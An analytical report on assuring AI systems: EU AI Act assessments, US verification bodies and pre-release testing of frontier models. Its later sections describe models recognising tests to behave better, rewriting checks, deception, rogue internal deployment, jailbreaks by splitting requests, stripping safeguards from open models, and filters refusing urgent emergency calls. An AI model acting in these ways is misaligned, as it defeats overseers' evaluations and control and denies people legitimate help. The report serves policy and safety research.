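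Under the AI Act, the provider of a biometric system normally chooses and pays the notified body that assesses it. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot try several at once, but it can still start with the most lenient. The Omnibus created an exception for certain systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying model. When these systems need an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can take the work away if the body performs badly. The provider still pays but no longer picks the assessor. This arrangement would be worth extending to other systems.

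Assessors lack access partly because of the law and partly because of contracts. Annex VII gives notified bodies good access to data but makes it hard for them to get access to the model's parameters. This would rarely matter for the call assistant, because an assessor can measure its errors by playing calls to it. It matters more if the assessor suspects hidden behaviour that no ordinary call would trigger. A provider that builds on another company's model may also lack the information the assessor wants.

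Reliance on documents is easier to correct. Assessors need the file because a test result alone can't show whether the company also used the test calls for training. But a certificate based only on the file mainly shows that the company's documents are consistent with each other, as PIP's were. The assessor should at least rerun a sample of the tests and try some new ones.

### The case for letting providers assess themselves

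Providers know their systems better than any outside assessor can. The engineers who built the call assistant know which accents it handles poorly and which fixes they rushed, while an assessor may have a few weeks to find out. Self-assessment is also faster. If every major update had to wait four months for a certificate, callers would have to use a system with known faults during that time.

The shortage of assessors strengthens this argument. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned a lack of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. If 2,000 systems needed certificates and ten notified bodies could each assess 40 a year, the last provider would wait five years. In the AI Act's preamble, EU legislators justified self-assessment for most Annex III uses partly on the grounds that professional certifiers had limited experience outside product safety.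 They described the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase.

Supporters of self-assessment can add that companies remain responsible, because an authority can demand the file later and fine them. The deterrent effect depends on the chance of an inspection. If an authority examines one file in fifty and the fine for a poor one is €2 million, the expected fine for a poor file is €40,000. A proper trial with 50 call-takers could easily cost more. Customers and courts may also punish a company for a dangerous product, but usually after someone has been hurt.

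People who know a system well also tend to share its designers' assumptions, which limits how much their knowledge helps them check it. An outside check can therefore be useful even when nobody has lied. The outside test of Epic's sepsis model, for example, exposed one such assumption, the company's definition of a correct prediction.

The shortage is a good reason to postpone a general requirement, but not to exempt systems whose errors can kill. Regulators could start by requiring a short outside test for those few uses and let the provider check the rest of the file. An independent laboratory could test each major version of the call assistant within days, using the kind of blind test described earlier.

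### Independent verification organisations

Several US states took up a similar idea in 2026. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, would be a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the new laws:

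- California passed a law in September under which a state agency can designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not oblige any developer or user of AI to get an evaluation. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- Connecticut set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards.
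- Virginia asked a state commission to study whether the idea is feasible and useful.

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory, but only for developers of the largest models. Kalkar and colleagues object that lawmakers have focused on these developers and on catastrophic risks, when everyday systems, such as those that screen job applicants, may also need checking.

They want each finding to apply only to a defined version, purpose, group of users and setting, and to list what the evaluator left out. A verified call assistant would need a further check before a centre with different callers or staffing could rely on the result. This would prevent a company from advertising one narrow test as approval of its whole brand, but it would make verification more expensive.

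Kalkar and colleagues argue for separating who pays from who evaluates, and discuss how a fund could collect and distribute the money. The Gujarat experiment supports their argument. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they have an interest in demand for such work. They admit that much of the knowledge needed to design the system does not yet exist.

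Because California's scheme is voluntary, a company with poor evidence can avoid the check by not applying, while one with good evidence will gladly pay for a favourable report. The scheme would have more effect if public buyers, such as call centres, refused to consider systems without a report.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outside assessors could use. It distinguishes an audit, which mostly examines results after release, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation builds and runs a system and is meant to help improve it.

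The assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews managers, developers, users and people the system affects, compares their answers, the data and the test results with a table of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. Interviewing different groups is a sensible protection against documents that make practice look better than it is. For example, call-takers may say they have no time for the careful human review of every ranking that a manager describes.

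The Carnegie Mellon University team tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six experts in auditing, assurance or governance. The early tests suggested that the method was usable in both organisations and could find problems specific to each system. They also showed that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters, since faults are usually cheaper to fix early.

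This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers ran both pilots themselves, and the experts judged how useful the method seemed without applying it to a system of their own. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better scores for an organisation's process lead to better results from its AI, and they call for larger and longer studies.

The pilots also could not show how many faults the method misses, because nobody knew all the faults in either system. Researchers could measure this in a similar way to human oversight. They could give ten assessment teams, working separately, the same realistic file and working system with 20 planted faults, such as test calls that also appear in the training data. If the teams found 14 faults on average but only five of the 20 appeared in every report, a provider's chance of passing would depend heavily on which team did the assessment.

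## What evidence is given before frontier general-purpose models are released?

A frontier general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer mainly tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, or do harm by itself. Developers publish a good deal of this evidence, but they choose most of the tests and pass marks themselves. Some models also now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Even good results are weak evidence that a product built on the model will work.

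### Why these models are harder to test

Testers of the call assistant can collect calls that resemble next year's, but testers of a general-purpose model can't collect a similar sample of its future uses, because people will build products on it that don't exist yet. A benchmark may therefore give a precise score but cover only a small part of what the model will do.

The worst harms may also be very rare. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in one of every 10 million conversations. A test of 100,000 ordinary conversations would have a 1% chance of including such a case, but if people held 100 million conversations with the model every day, about ten would give such help. Testers therefore search for the worst behaviour they can provoke instead of estimating an average.

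Testers cannot study these harms in real use, for example by running a trial to find out whether a model helps someone release a pathogen. They have to measure something safer, such as whether the model can solve problems that arise in laboratory work, and then argue about what the result implies.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that summarises the model's tests. Many also have a general policy on managing risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

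Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who is trying to get the most out of it. Testers might put the model in an isolated network and see whether it can break into a server. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. These studies come closest to measuring the danger but take much longer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

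In adversarial tests, people try to get past the model's safeguards, for example by splitting a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but if a team finds nothing in 200 hours, a more patient or better-informed attacker may still succeed. The Singapore Consensus warns that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

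Behavioural tests examine what a model does when no one encourages it to misbehave. For example, testers ask it to fix a program so that it passes its checks, then see whether the model fixes the program or rewrites the checks. Testers also look for deception and for actions that exceed the model's permissions.

Finally, the developer judges whether its safeguards are good enough by comparing the test results with the danger levels in its framework. It then explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, much as a car maker does in a safety case. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a reasonable response to an unclear result, but the release then depends on safeguards that have been checked only through adversarial testing.

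### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show compliance. The Code names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

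Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, describe the Code's process as a continuous cycle in which the company identifies risks, assesses their likelihood and severity, reduces them, monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The company must consider the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and setting make possible).

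A signatory also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. It normally has to use outside evaluators too, unless, for instance, it searches for qualified ones and finds none. Like the provider of a high-risk system, the signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, but unlike that provider, it sends its explanation to a public authority.

The Code also covers responsibilities inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating them makes sense because a manager who wants to release a model should not be the only person judging its tests.

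### Voluntary access in the United States

No US federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

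The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. Classified tests are unlikely to leak into training data, but a hospital or call centre can't find out which tests a model passed.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the framework covers only closed US models with leading hacking abilities and exempts US models that anyone can download. One argument for the exemption is that closed models should reach a dangerous ability first, since the Singapore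 Consensus estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind. An argument against it is that a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The government has gone beyond voluntary access. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making such a process "the long-term default".

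Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. This seems fair, since a company that skips a voluntary review now has good reason to fear being forced to withdraw its model. A formal licence would at least have public criteria.

### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

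The accord had no deadlines until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

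Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Until they report, their appointment is evidence that an audit is planned, not that the model is safe. The companies choose the auditors themselves, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

### Three proposals in Congress

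Three proposals would replace these promises with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who runs the tests and what a developer must achieve:

| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
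| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

By contrast, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act of July wanted uniform national standards to avoid rules that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

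The SAFE AI Act has the best design for gathering evidence because it would put evaluators inside companies, where they can see more than visitors can. This would reverse the arrangement at Boeing, where the manufacturer's employees represented the regulator. The Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow. OpenAI went from releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 by November.

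### A release that tests stopped

Test results can change a release decision even when no law requires it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

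The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a serious problem and that the company will sometimes accept a delay because of one. It is much weaker evidence about the models that pass, because a developer can improve a model's score either by removing the cause of bad behaviour or by training the model until the behaviour no longer appears in the tests. Blind tests, preferably run by someone outside the company, could help show which of these the developer has done.

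### What METR's reviews added

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the possibility that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a large speed-up before research became fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, was not public.

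METR had access to internal data for its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

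The outside review produced an estimate of the speed-up and a correction to the company's account. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk under review, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement, much as drivers have to trust RDW's on Tesla. Anthropic could show the full evidence to a second reviewer or a public authority without publishing it.

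METR has also questioned whether release is the right moment to test. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Evidence collected just before public release would come too late for this kind of danger.

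### When a model recognises the test

According to Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model may recognise a test from details such as a fictional company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files. Training can make it behave differently in situations that look artificial, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

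A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a result. Let *b* be the share of real tasks in which a model misbehaves, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in a test it recognises, and its behaviour is otherwise the same, then:

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of all tests. If it recognises 90%, then 3,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300 tests it doesn't recognise. Nobody knows exactly what share of tests a model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

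Regulators have seen products behave differently during tests before. In 2015, US authorities found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The difference showed up in measurements taken on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI developer may not know that its model has learned to recognise tests.

Developers can make tests more realistic, replay tasks from real use, and compare test results with a sample of what the model does after a limited release. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests that still work when a model can recognise them, and for secure access for independent testers. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the supervision.

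### Tools and repeated attempts

A test result also depends on what the tester gives the model. A model that can only write text may fail to break into a server but succeed when given a web browser, a way to run code and more time. Bengio and colleagues note that more of the recent progress comes from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to answer. Users may therefore find a model more capable than its developer did before release.

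A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker who can check whether an attack works needs only one success. A model that finds a working attack in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A useful report would therefore state the number of attempts as well as the tools and the time.

For models that people can download, the tester should also try removing the safeguards. A determined user can retrain such a model to answer requests it used to refuse, so the developer's test results with the safeguards in place don't apply to the retrained version.

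### Risks that benchmarks hardly cover

Prandi and colleagues measured how well public benchmarks match the Code. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. A question could belong to several categories:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
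| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large question counts overstate how much the benchmarks test. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. The study treats a wrong answer to these as a hallucination, although the model may not know the fact. MMLU's total of 115,700 also seems to include about 100,000 practice questions from other sources, because the test that developers normally report has only about 14,000.

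The zeros are less alarming than they look. The study covered six benchmarks, not "the entire public benchmark corpus" as Caban says, and left out more relevant ones. For example, it omitted SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, even though Prandi and colleagues list it in their own survey of industry practice. The count also excludes developers' private tests of dangerous abilities. Experts labelled 597 questions to check the model's sorting, and its labels agreed well with theirs. However, a sample of that size would probably contain no questions from the rarest categories, so it couldn't show how accurately the model identifies them.

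The study establishes that a high score on these popular benchmarks is no evidence about loss of control. A developer needs other tests to satisfy the Code, and a regulator should ask which test supports each claim about each risk.

### What the maker of a high-risk system can infer

If the company behind the call assistant builds it on a frontier model, the developer's system card can help it decide which models to reject and which faults to look for. If the card shows that a model often follows instructions hidden in the text it processes, the company should assume that a caller could manipulate the queue, and test for that. A documented weakness is a good reason to test even when the developer found it in a very different setting.

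Good results are a weaker guide to how the assistant will perform. The company can't infer from them how often it will misplace a cardiac arrest, how it will handle regional accents, or whether call-takers will notice its mistakes. The company may also have changed the model's behaviour by adding its own instructions, tools or training. The Singapore Consensus similarly says that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, deployers and others, and that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability alone.

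A safeguard that makes the general model safer could make the assistant worse. If a caller reports a homemade bomb, or gas from mixed cleaning products, a filter against weapons requests might stop the model from processing the transcript. The developer could count that refusal as a success, but it would leave the call centre with an unranked urgent call. The company should include such calls in its tests and send any call the model refuses to process straight to a call-taker.

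The company should also include the complete loss of the model in its robustness tests. A European call centre whose assistant ran on Claude Fable 5 could have lost access to the model for almost three weeks in June, for reasons unrelated to emergency calls. The company could keep a second model ready that has passed the same tests.
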